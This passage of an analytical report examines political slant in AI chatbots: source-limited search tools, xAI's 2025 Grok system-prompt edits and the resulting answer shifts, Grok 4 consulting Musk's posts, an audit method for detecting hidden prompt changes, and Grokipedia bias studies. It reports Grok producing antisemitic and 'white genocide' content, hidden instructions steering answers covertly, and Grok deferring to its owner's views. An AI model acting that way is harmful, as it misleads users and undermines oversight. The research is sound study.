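An article from a conservative outlet may still support an answer that the outlet's readers dislike. When Harwell asked the tool to name the best president, it cited a Fox News article and answered that Barack Obama had the highest favourability among living presidents in recent polls. Fox's opinion hosts and news reporters share a website, so a list of permitted sites lets in both. David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, told Harwell that Trump's allies can assert a new version of the past but cannot change what people said and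 archived in earlier years.

The model may also start with a firm position. Triedman and Shmatikov asked models to choose a side on 107 disputed issues, taken from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, before showing them any documents. In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of the answers took the same side. Every model they tested on the full set had some issues on which one-sided arguments did not change its position.

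### When the choice of sources matters more

On many other issues the documents changed the answer. Triedman and Shmatikov tested nine models, though four of them only on the ten issues that divided the other five most. They asked each question in six neutral wordings and supplied either no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments against one, or equal numbers for each side. Without any arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when given only arguments against it.

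A single dissenting document can undo most of this effect. When researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B only arguments against Obama's health-care law, every answer condemned the law. After they added one argument in its favour, 6.7% of answers did. Truth Search's list of permitted sites makes a dissenting page unlikely to reach the model, and this may be the list's strongest effect.

The documents in this experiment were persuasive arguments that were always on the subject, whereas Truth Search mostly retrieves news articles, and often irrelevant ones. A better search of the same conservative sites, one that found their opinion columns on the question, might therefore move its answers further than the present tool does. The size of the effect would also depend on the model. On the ten most divisive issues, Grok 3 scored about 39% above the median on a measure of how far arguments could make a model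 change sides. A search feature can also remove caution that the maker trained into a model. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of its answers without documents, but stopped refusing once it had some, even when they were balanced.

Retrieved documents can skew a model's answers even when everything in them is accurate. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 210 controversial questions, adding accurate but one-sided documents to the collection the models searched. All four shifted towards the side the documents favoured, and the shift grew with the number of documents. Checking each sentence of such an answer would reveal no errors. The researchers largely corrected the shift by giving the model equal numbers of supporting and opposing documents and telling it not to favour a side. In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological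 Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's answers pick up the ideological framing of the texts it retrieves. The effect was strongest at medium settings of the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

Sources should matter most for events that happened after the model's training, because the model has no earlier knowledge to check them against. When CJR's reporter asked Truth Search for the latest news on the Iran war, all ten sources were from Fox News. Suppose an air strike destroys a building, officials call it a weapons depot, and witnesses call it a clinic. If the permitted sites carry only the officials' account, the model will report that the building was a depot and cite its source accurately. CJR does not quote the answer about Iran, so it is unclear whether that answer was one-sided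 in this way.

Limiting sources affects an answer most when the facts are still in dispute and the permitted outlets carry only one version. A recent subject is not enough by itself. In the case of the answer about crime in Washington, Trump's news conference was new, but the official crime figures were public, and conservative outlets could report them too.

Limiting a chatbot to approved sites does little to stop it from stating an established fact, as a newer product shows. The Trump administration opened America.gov on 29 September 2026, a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok and draws only on federal, state and local government websites, according to Financial Express' *What is America.gov?* (2026). Trump had called the 2020 election rigged more than 100 times in the first half of 2026. When asked about the election, the chatbot at first answered that Biden had won by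 306 electoral votes to 232. It soon stopped answering the question, saying that it does not take political inquiries. The refusal must have come from an instruction or a filter, since the list of permitted sites had not prevented the earlier answer.

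## Grok's written instructions and how far they move its answers

xAI rewrote Grok's system prompt repeatedly in 2025, sometimes soon after Musk had complained about an answer, and it published many of the texts. Grok is therefore an unusually well-documented case of what written instructions alone can do to a chatbot's politics.

### How an instruction changes an answer

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, using all the text so far to calculate how likely every possible next word is. The system prompt is at the start of that text, so it affects every calculation without changing the model's weights. The model tends to follow the prompt because post-training rewarded answers that followed such instructions.

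*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) gives an example in which the same model answered a question about abortion policy under two system prompts. When the prompt only called it a helpful assistant, the model listed the common ground and the main points of dispute. The second prompt gave it the role of a respected member of a conservative Christian community, with an instruction never to mention its faith. The model then wrote that societies should protect "the most vulnerable and defenseless" and recommended adoption and more support for mothers, with no sign that a hidden instruction had shaped its answer.

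An instruction can only draw on what the model has already learned. Telling the model to be bold can make it choose other arguments or drop its qualifications, but it doesn't teach the model any economics. The same instruction may therefore affect its answers differently depending on the subject.

xAI's public collection of Grok's system prompts includes separate texts for the chat assistant, search summaries, a feature that explains posts on X, and the bot that replies to users there, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*. The two worst incidents of 2025 involved the reply bot. PolitiFact reports that people call it by tagging @grok under a post, and that it often answers in fewer than 450 characters.

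### The instructions of 2025

In February 2025 users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had worked at OpenAI and made it without asking for approval. He called the instruction "obviously not in line with our values", according to The Decoder (2025), and the company removed it. Users could find it because xAI left its system prompts open to view. Babuschkin wrote at the time that people should be able to see "what it is we're asking Grok to do".

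The next instruction also concerned a single topic, but it affected answers to unrelated questions. Early on 14 May somebody changed the prompt of the bot on X, and for several hours it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white people there are victims of an organized campaign of killing, when users asked about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of HBO Max. xAI called the change unauthorized and admitted that it had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", but did not name the person responsible, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The company promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

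The May text accompanied every question, including the one about baseball, and apparently nothing in it limited when Grok should apply it. xAI never released the text, so its exact wording is unknown.

On 6 or 7 July (reports differ), xAI added instructions that named no topic. Musk had complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media". The company now told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid claims that are "politically incorrect, as long as they are well substantiated". An instruction from May had only warned it against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Soon after the July change, a user reported an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

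On 8 July the bot on X praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to the software around the bot, which it said had been active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Some reports instead blame the line about politically incorrect claims, which was not among those xAI listed as responsible. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the company's list. One line described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others were instructions to reply like a human, keep things engaging and reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which in a hateful thread amounted to an instruction to join in.

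In the published line, xAI at least asked for evidence, whereas in the lines it blamed, it asked the bot to imitate its users. xAI said it had identified those lines through repeated experiments with the instructions, a kind of removal test. But outsiders could not have noticed the text in advance. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the sentence about giving offence appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was running unpublished instructions less than two months after promising transparency.

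xAI apologized and withdrew the permission to be politically incorrect. Grok's answers then moved clearly to the left for a few days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. On 11 July the company told Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On 15 July it brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. The withdrawal had never covered the whole product range, because Willison found the permission in the instructions of the new Grok 4 on 11 July, after xAI had taken it out of Grok 3's.

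### The New York Times experiment

The New York Times measured the effect of these edits in *How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image*, which New England Public Media (2025) described as based on thousands of Grok's answers. The reporters used 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, they sent the questions to Grok through the API, preceded by system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. This let them recreate Grok as it was in May or early July, after xAI had changed the prompts.

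Under the 11 July instructions, more than half of Grok's answers moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times as quoted by FlowingData. That leaves at most about six of the 41 answers unchanged.

The reporters also tested "Unprompted Grok", The Decoder's name for a version that xAI offers to businesses without these editorial instructions. It gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Most tests place ChatGPT and Gemini somewhat to the left, however, so Unprompted Grok may be left of centre too.

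One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May instructions, Grok said it could not answer "without neutral statistics". Under the 6 July instructions, it answered that "data and analysis suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents".

The July lines that reporters quoted contain nothing about violence, but they encouraged the model to state unwelcome conclusions, which makes declining to answer harder. They also included an instruction to treat opinions from the media as biased, which may have changed the evidence it used. In June, Grok had told a user on X that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support that claim, which provoked Musk's complaint about legacy media. The July answer was about the number of incidents, so both statements could be true, and the apparent change of sides could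 come from the use of a different statistic.

Much of the slant that Grok showed on X that summer disappeared when the reporters removed the instructions, so by the removal test it was mostly not a value difference. It wasn't topic-level filtering either, because the July instructions named no subject and still shifted most of the answers. While the instructions were in place, users saw what looked like a change of values, but the company could undo it in a minute by deleting the text.

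The API doesn't reproduce the whole product, however. The bot on X also reads the thread it is replying to, which xAI said was an important part of what went wrong on 8 July. The reporters could use only the historical prompts they had, which may not always match what xAI was running. The result also applies to the Grok of mid-2025, and only tests of later versions can show whether xAI has since trained a similar stance into the weights.

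### Why economic and social answers moved apart

The Times took the split between subjects as a sign that Musk has limited control over Grok through its instructions. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the newspaper that Grok is "not that easy to control" and still criticizes Musk every day, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). Limited control doesn't explain why a third of the answers moved away from Musk's views.

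The wording of the instructions suggests a reason. The published lines tell Grok to discount opinions from the media, to think independently, and to state unpopular conclusions when the evidence supports them. None of them tells it to be conservative. How these instructions change its answers depends on what the model already treats as good evidence.

Suppose a model has learned a strong case from economics textbooks that rent control reduces the supply of housing, and an equally strong case from field experiments that employers discriminate against some applicants. An ordinary assistant hedges on both subjects. If the company tells the model to be blunt and follow the evidence, it states both conclusions plainly, and its answers score further right on rent control and further left on discrimination. This would also fit heise online's report that the gap between Grok's answers on different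 subjects had grown.

Grok's answers about gender fit this explanation less well. On 8 July it said that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said that science recognizes two. Its answer to this social question had moved sharply to the right. The model may have settled on a simple biological argument once its instructions allowed one. Or the instructions may have had some political direction after all, since people who praise "politically incorrect" opinions usually mean right-wing ones, and a model trained on their writing will have learned the association.

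Post-training may also play a part. eWeek reports that researchers attribute the leftward lean of most chatbots partly to training that encourages "kind and fair" answers. Such training probably affects answers about discrimination more than answers about tax rates, so answers on social issues would be harder to shift with an instruction. But this better explains why those answers stayed on the left than why they moved further left. Chance alone is a poor explanation because it would have scattered the moves across all subjects.

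Giving Grok a plain instruction to be conservative would help settle this. If the July text mainly made Grok blunter, the plain instruction should move both its economic and social answers to the right. If the social answers still did not move right, the obstacle would be in the model's weights.

### Grok 4 and Musk's posts

Grok 4 sometimes consulted Musk's opinions without being instructed to. In July 2025 the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and requested a one-word answer. Grok displayed the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views" and went through 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages before answering "Israel", Gizmodo reported. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, got the same answer on his first attempt. The model's reasoning log showed that it had searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine,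 Gaza or Hamas.

Others saw similar searches after questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). A question about the best type of mango did not lead to such a search.

Willison asked Grok to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. eWeek reports that a July update included an instruction to give Musk's posts extra weight, but the texts Willison obtained don't contain it. A chatbot can invent instructions when asked for them, but the political lines Willison received match the prompt that xAI published. His best guess was that Grok looked up Musk when a user wanted an opinion because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI.

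xAI's explanation on 15 July was much the same. When a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. Two days earlier, a comment in the prompt had described this as not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the model itself. For the time being, xAI added a line requiring that answers "stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

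Unlike the July slant, this habit would have survived the removal of Grok's instructions, because no instruction had produced it. It came from the weights together with the search tool, and xAI used an instruction to suppress it. A business that gave the same model a search tool and its own system prompt might have seen the behaviour return, at least until xAI retrained the model.

It was still poor evidence of a settled view on the Middle East. When another user asked Grok the same question, it searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, it ran five searches and produced a table of arguments for each side, despite the one-word limit. Musk's views affected the answer when the user asked for Grok's own opinion, and apparently much less when the user asked about the conflict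 itself.

### Detecting a change from outside

Users discovered the February line by reading it, but they could not read the text that xAI blamed for the posts of 8 July. Kröger and Barkett therefore tested a way to detect a change of instructions from the answers alone. They adapted other researchers' method for checking whether someone had copied a company's system prompt.

An auditor writes a few open questions on a sensitive subject and asks each one several times, then does the same at a later date. A separate program turns every answer into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. The auditor averages the vectors from each date into μ₁ and μ₂ and calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two averages point in exactly the same direction:

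s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖)

Some difference is inevitable, because a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice. To find out how much difference chance alone would produce, the auditor pools the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two groups, and calculates the similarity again. After many such reshuffles,

p = (number of reshuffles with a similarity of *s* or lower) / (number of reshuffles)

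If only 4 of 1,000 reshuffles produce groups as different as the real ones, p is 0.004. Kröger and Barkett count a p below 0.05 as a sign that the instructions have changed.

They tried this on pairs of system prompts, in which the second prompt was either an altered version of the first or identical to it. In one experiment they added a religious outlook to a short neutral prompt. In another they added sympathy for a conspiracy theory or political scandal, told the model to keep quiet about it, and asked only general political questions. For Grok 4, they rewrote several lines of xAI's published prompt to favour traditional values, limited government and "Judeo-Christian ethics".

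| Change to the prompt | Model | Altered pairs detected | Identical pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious outlook | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Hidden sympathy for a conspiracy theory or scandal | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Hidden sympathy for a conspiracy theory or scandal | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
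| Hidden sympathy for a conspiracy theory or scandal | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conservative Christian version of xAI's prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The perfect score on Grok is less impressive than it looks because all 37 altered pairs used the same rewritten prompt, which repeatedly mentioned conservative or religious principles, and one of the five test questions was about religion in public institutions. Kröger and Barkett could not test the real May 2025 text because xAI had kept it secret. A small edit like the one about politically incorrect claims would be a harder test.

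The method can also pick up changes that don't matter, even spelling mistakes in a system prompt, and it assumes that the model itself has stayed the same. It detects that the answers have changed but not whether they moved left or right, so someone would still have to read them or score them as the Times did. At a threshold of 0.05, an auditor who tested one subject every day would expect about 18 false alarms a year from a chatbot whose instructions never changed. Checking less often can miss short episodes. The faulty update of July 2025 was active for 16 hours, and a weekly check would have had roughly a one in ten chance of falling within that time.

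### What xAI publishes now

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* credited xAI with regularly releasing the full system prompts for its Grok products. It found no such openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. But in April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI company that publishes the prompts of its chat products. By the end of May, SourcePulse showed no updates to xAI's public collection of prompts for six months.

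If SourcePulse's record is right, the published collection is older than Grok 4.20, the model Musk advertised as "based" in February 2026, so it can't show how much of that model's behaviour came from its instructions.

The Grok 4 prompt from mid-2025, which Kröger and Barkett reprint, deals mostly with subscriptions, tools and the layout of answers. Besides the July lines about the media and politically incorrect claims, it includes an instruction to look for sources that represent all sides when a controversial question needs a search. Grok may ignore a forced format, but should then offer a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. For questions about its own preferences, Grok should not search X or the web and should trust its "own knowledge and values". It may reveal these guidelines only when a user explicitly asks.

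SpaceXAI says in general terms that the Grok 4.5 prompts promote truth-seeking, but this does not show which way they push the answers. The July 2025 prompts had much the same stated purpose and moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right.

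## Grok's leaning across versions and in Grokipedia

When the New York Times tested Grok without its political instructions in 2025, the model answered much as ChatGPT or Gemini did. Tests of later versions suggest that Grok now differs from its rivals even without those instructions, mainly on immigration, crime and gender. Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI had Grok write, provides a separate check on Grok's leaning because it covers many people no user had asked about.

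### Grok 4 in 2025

Promptfoo, the testing company that placed Grok 4 left of centre, ran its test in July 2025, shortly after the model's release. It gave four models the same 2,500 political statements, most of them generated by software from a few examples. It instructed each model to agree or disagree in one sentence, without hedging or claiming neutrality. A language model then scored every answer from 0 (strongly right-wing) to 1 (strongly left-wing).

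| Model | Average score | Answers near the centre | Answers at either extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.745 | 6.0% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.718 | 5.5% | 57.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.655 | 2.1% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.646 | 16.1% | 38.7% |

Grok's average was almost the same as Claude's, but it came from firm answers on both the left and the right. Grok strongly agreed that corporate tax rates should be lower and that companies should share their profits with workers. It also rejected public ownership of utilities, a right-wing answer, and the claim that subsidies for renewable energy distort the market, a left-wing one, so a habit of agreeing with every statement doesn't explain the mix. Its answers were well to the left of the other models' on 521 statements and well to the right on 306.

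Grok's firmness more likely came from training than from xAI's instruction to be "politically incorrect", which Promptfoo suggests made Grok contrarian. The configuration Promptfoo published sends the statements through the API without that instruction. The ban on hedging must have contributed too, although the other three models had the same ban and gave extreme answers less often.

Promptfoo also claims that Grok is harsher on Musk's companies than its rivals are, but the figures don't show this. Grok averaged 0.514 on statements about Musk and his companies, compared with 0.655 overall. The scale measures left and right, not praise and blame, and a lower score is further to the right. Defending Tesla against regulation would also have lowered Grok's score. The write-up is careless about method too, since it names three different OpenAI models as the main judge. The choice probably made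 little difference to Grok's position. When all four tested models scored all the answers, Grok's average stayed between 0.628 and 0.685.

That autumn Brookings tested the paid consumer version, with xAI's instructions in place. Compared with David Rozado's earlier results, Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass, the only mainstream chatbot to do so. On Pew's quiz it came out as an "establishment liberal", on the left of the scale. The two results are compatible, although Brookings presents the difference between them as a sign of how unreliable such quizzes are. A chatbot that starts well to the left can move a long way right and still be left of the middle.

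Other evidence from 2025 also gives little sign that Grok leaned right. According to Miller, a Manhattan Institute report from early that year ranked Grok a close second to Gemini for lack of political bias. In the public ratings from late summer, Grok was the most left-leaning model.

### Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3

Musk and other users of X promoted Grok 4.20 with its answers to yes-or-no questions. Grok denied that America is on stolen land and answered "No" when asked whether Trump is racist. Miller reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all declined to give a one-word answer to the question about Trump. Grok also endorsed the strike on Iran, while Claude and Gemini declined to say yes or no.

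Musk praised an AI that "doesn't equivocate", but these examples show political direction as well as firmness. Grok 4 was already firm in July 2025, when most of its firm answers were on the left. For instance, it strongly supported a national minimum wage of $15. That answer was as unequivocal as the one about stolen land, but it would not have helped promote a "non-woke" chatbot.

Two tests of Grok 4.3, the next version examined, are more informative than these hand-picked examples. In the Washington Post's test, Grok's one-sided answers split almost evenly between left and right. In the other, a Swedish study titled *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write texts about Swedish politics shortly before the election of 13 September 2026. They combined 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, press releases and letters, with 107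 policy proposals, 97 of them from websites that match voters with parties. They sent the requests in Swedish through an API service, without xAI's consumer instructions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the resulting texts into five classes, from purely in favour of the proposal (+2) to purely against it (−2). A model's position on a proposal is its average score over all the tasks. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and the French model Mistral had similar positions throughout. ChatGPT's model differed from them mainly by writing more balanced texts, whereas Grok differed in which proposals it supported.

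| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Deport people immediately for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

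Most of this table could have a non-political explanation. The requests behind it were meant to be neutral, but one was for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites a text in favour. No model argued mainly against any of the 107 proposals in most of its texts, and Grok argued purely in favour more often than any other model. If Grok endorses whatever proposal it is asked to write about, it will look conservative on every conservative one.

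The last row is evidence against that explanation, because the proposal is a liberal one and Grok mostly opposed it. Grok also ranked the proposals differently from the other models. Its positions had an average correlation of 0.63 with theirs (1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly), while the other five models averaged between 0.77 and 0.82. Adding the same amount of support to every proposal would leave the correlation unchanged, so Grok seems to have different preferences as well as a greater willingness to support proposals in general.

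Despite these preferences, Grok's texts were not significantly closer, in the statistical sense, to any one party than to another. They were equally far from the positions of the centre-left Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates. Grok followed 93% of the requests to argue for a proposal and 97% of the requests to argue against one, so the difference is in what it writes when nobody specifies a side. The exact figures are provisional because Bruinsma and colleagues have not finished checking Gemini's classifications against human ones.

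The Swedish results agree with the Post's on gender. In the Post's American test, Grok 4.3 took only the right-leaning side on trans rights. The July 2025 instructions, by contrast, moved Grok right mainly on the economy and government, and often moved it left on social issues. Both tests of Grok 4.3 left out xAI's consumer instructions, so training is the most likely cause of its conservatism on gender.

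On the removal test, this looks more like a value difference than the slant of 2025 did. It is harder to judge how broad the difference is. xAI is unlikely to have prepared Grok for a question about Swedish nurses, but Musk campaigns on immigration, crime and gender, and training aimed at those subjects in American politics could easily carry over to Sweden. The proposals on which Grok differed most give no sign of a comparable gap on taxes or welfare.

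There seems to be no independent political test of Grok 4.5 or 4.6, the versions of July and August 2026. SpaceXAI's "bias rate" doesn't indicate which way a model leans, so it can't show whether the pattern in Grok 4.3 has lasted.

### What xAI is known to have done in training

The best evidence about xAI's political post-training concerns its instructions to "AI tutors", the people who rate and correct Grok's answers. Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* summarizes a Business Insider investigation into those instructions. Tutors were told to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok was not supposed to impose an opinion that confirmed or denied a user's bias, or to claim that both sides of a debate had merit when they did not.

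The rule about both sides could explain much of Grok's firmness. A tutor who follows it marks down a balanced answer whenever one side seems weak to her, and the rule doesn't specify which side that is. On the minimum wage, she might think the opponents have the weaker case. The warning about "woke ideology" favors right-leaning answers, but only on subjects people associate with the phrase. Training on such ratings should produce an assistant that takes a side on most questions and leans right on gender and immigration, but isn't conservative about everything. Grok 4.3 fits that description fairly well.

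The fit is suggestive but proves little, because the guidance is older than the model. In September 2025 xAI laid off at least 500 people from the team that prepared and labelled its training data and began hiring specialist tutors instead, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. Nobody outside xAI knows what it told the remaining tutors about politics, or whether it gave political criteria to the language model that judged Grok 4.20's answers during training.

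On 20 June 2025 Musk announced a much more ambitious plan, in which xAI would use Grok 3.5, or "maybe we should call it 4", to rewrite all of human knowledge (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). Grok would add missing information and delete errors, and xAI would then retrain it on the result. Musk's reason was that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*. He separately asked X users for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Snoswell notes that nobody outside xAI knows whether the company trained on their replies.

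There is no public evidence that xAI carried out the rewriting plan either. Grok 4 appeared less than three weeks after Musk's post, which is hardly enough time to rewrite a training corpus and train a model on it. xAI had more time for later versions, and the training data for Grok 4.5 include text that the company generated itself. But AI companies commonly generate mathematics and programming exercises for their models, so this doesn't show that xAI rewrote material on history or politics. Grokipedia is the nearest thing to a rewritten corpus that the public can read.

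### Grokipedia's biographies

Grokipedia opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. No user's question shaped them, so they are a good test of how broad Grok's leaning is. But xAI chose how to prompt the model and what sources to give it, and either choice could slant an article, so the articles are a poor test of whether the leaning has been removed from the model itself.

Many Grokipedia articles resemble their Wikipedia counterparts, so researchers can compare them in pairs. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), one of the first such studies, found that Grokipedia's articles on American and British legislators cited weaker sources than Wikipedia's. It also examined two articles that differed greatly from Wikipedia's, on Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, and Pramila Jayapal, a left-wing member of Congress. Both Grokipedia articles gave more prominence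 to alleged controversies. Because both politicians are on the left, these two articles can't show whether Grokipedia treats the right differently.

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, made a much larger comparison. They took 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023 and gave both articles about each to four models: Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each judge rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The researchers then gave every politician his or her party's scores on nine dimensions that political scientists had coded, including economic policy, immigration, LGBT equality and populism, and fitted the equation

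Wikipedia's rating − Grokipedia's rating = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₉x₉

Each *x* is the party's position on one dimension, in standard deviations from the average. Each β is the effect of that dimension when the other eight stay the same, and α is the gap for a politician who is average on all nine.

The judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased one way or the other, against 29.7% of Wikipedia's. The constant α was −0.165, so Grokipedia was more favourable than Wikipedia to the average politician. The largest effect was for economic policy (−0.226). The further right a politician's party was on the economy, the more favourable Grokipedia's article was relative to Wikipedia's. For LGBT equality the effect was +0.172, so support for it went with a relatively more favourable article in Wikipedia. Both effects are less than a quarter of a step on the rating scale. Grokipedia also favoured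 politicians from parties committed to free elections and democratic norms, so describing it simply as right-wing doesn't fit all the results.

In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared the political lean of biographies in Grokipedia and Wikipedia. They used a program that estimates, for each sentence, the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the average of the first estimate minus the average of the second, and the shift is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's. For example, both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law against abortion, but Grokipedia first introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The estimated probability that the author supports conservatives was close to zero for Wikipedia's sentence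 and close to one for Grokipedia's.

In February 2026, 89% of the 572 Republican biographies leaned further right in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Among the 590 Democratic ones, 53% did, and the average shift was practically zero. The pattern was the same in November, when the sample had grown to 1,614 politicians. For the 1,022 with a voting record in Congress, Koch and Posztos could relate the shift to a standard score of how conservatively a politician has voted, from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative:

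shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A politician with a score of +0.5 therefore moves about 0.18 to the right, and one with a score of −0.5 moves about 0.05 to the left. A politician with a score of roughly −0.3 doesn't move, which helps explain why the average Democrat hardly moves. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. Their equation supports the stretching, but its constant of 0.067 adds a rightward shift for everyone, which makes the stretch lopsided. The constant alone doesn't prove a bias, because zero on a scale of votes in Congress isn't necessarily a neutral point for a biography.

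The study also found no evidence of favouritism by Grokipedia's owner. Musk's political fund, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 on the races of 27 Republicans in the sample. Their biographies moved 0.172 to the right, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money, a difference well within the margin of error.

The two studies agree about conservative politicians, whom Grokipedia describes in more conservative terms and more favourably than Wikipedia does. Their findings about the left are harder to reconcile. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. If so, socially liberal ministers should also have received more favourable articles, but Vlahos and colleagues found that support for LGBT equality was associated with slightly less favourable treatment in Grokipedia.

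In the American study, Grokipedia added only conservative-sounding language to Republican biographies, but added liberal-sounding and conservative-sounding language to Democratic ones in nearly equal amounts. An article that describes a Democrat's beliefs in the warm terms of her admirers and then reports her opponents' attacks would produce that mix. A judge asked whether the article favours her might then rate it neutral or slightly negative. The samples may also explain part of the conflict between the studies, since one covers governments around the world and the other covers only Americans.

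Neither study had people check the ratings, and the four model judges applied very different standards. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude rated 25% neutral. All four gave the same rating in 24% of cases, although their ratings rarely leaned in opposite directions. Claude probably has the most influence on the combined figures because it gave non-neutral ratings most often.

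Comparing two articles about the same person reduces this problem. If a judge is too generous to texts about socially liberal politicians, it will overrate both articles about such a politician, and subtracting one rating from the other cancels the error. But the judges may well prefer Wikipedia's style, since language models learn from large amounts of Wikipedia, and subtraction does not cancel that preference. Vlahos and colleagues also based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's rules. When they repeated part of the test without the definition, 86% of the ratings stayed the same, but removing the definition does not remove a preference learned in training. Grok's own ratings are somewhat reassuring, because it too found slightly more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia (0.42 against 0.38 on average, ignoring direction), even though Grokipedia's style was probably familiar to it.

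Koch and Posztos acknowledge a different weakness in the program used in the American study, which is that it cannot distinguish describing a position from endorsing it. Calling DeWine a longstanding opponent of abortion, for example, may simply be accurate. Longer biographies that gave more detail about every politician's beliefs would look stretched even if their author had no political leaning. But article length doesn't seem to fully explain the pattern, because the pattern was about as strong in the pairs closest in length.

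Grokipedia passes part of the breadth test. It differs from Wikipedia in a consistent way across hundreds of politicians, many of them long retired, and xAI is very unlikely to have adjusted their entries one by one. But human editors write Wikipedia, so this comparison doesn't set Grok against other models, as the tests of chatbots do. Koch and Posztos concede that an encyclopedia written by ChatGPT or Claude might stretch the spectrum in the same way. The stretching would then be a general feature of language models, unconnected to Musk or xAI.

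### Grok as a fact-checker

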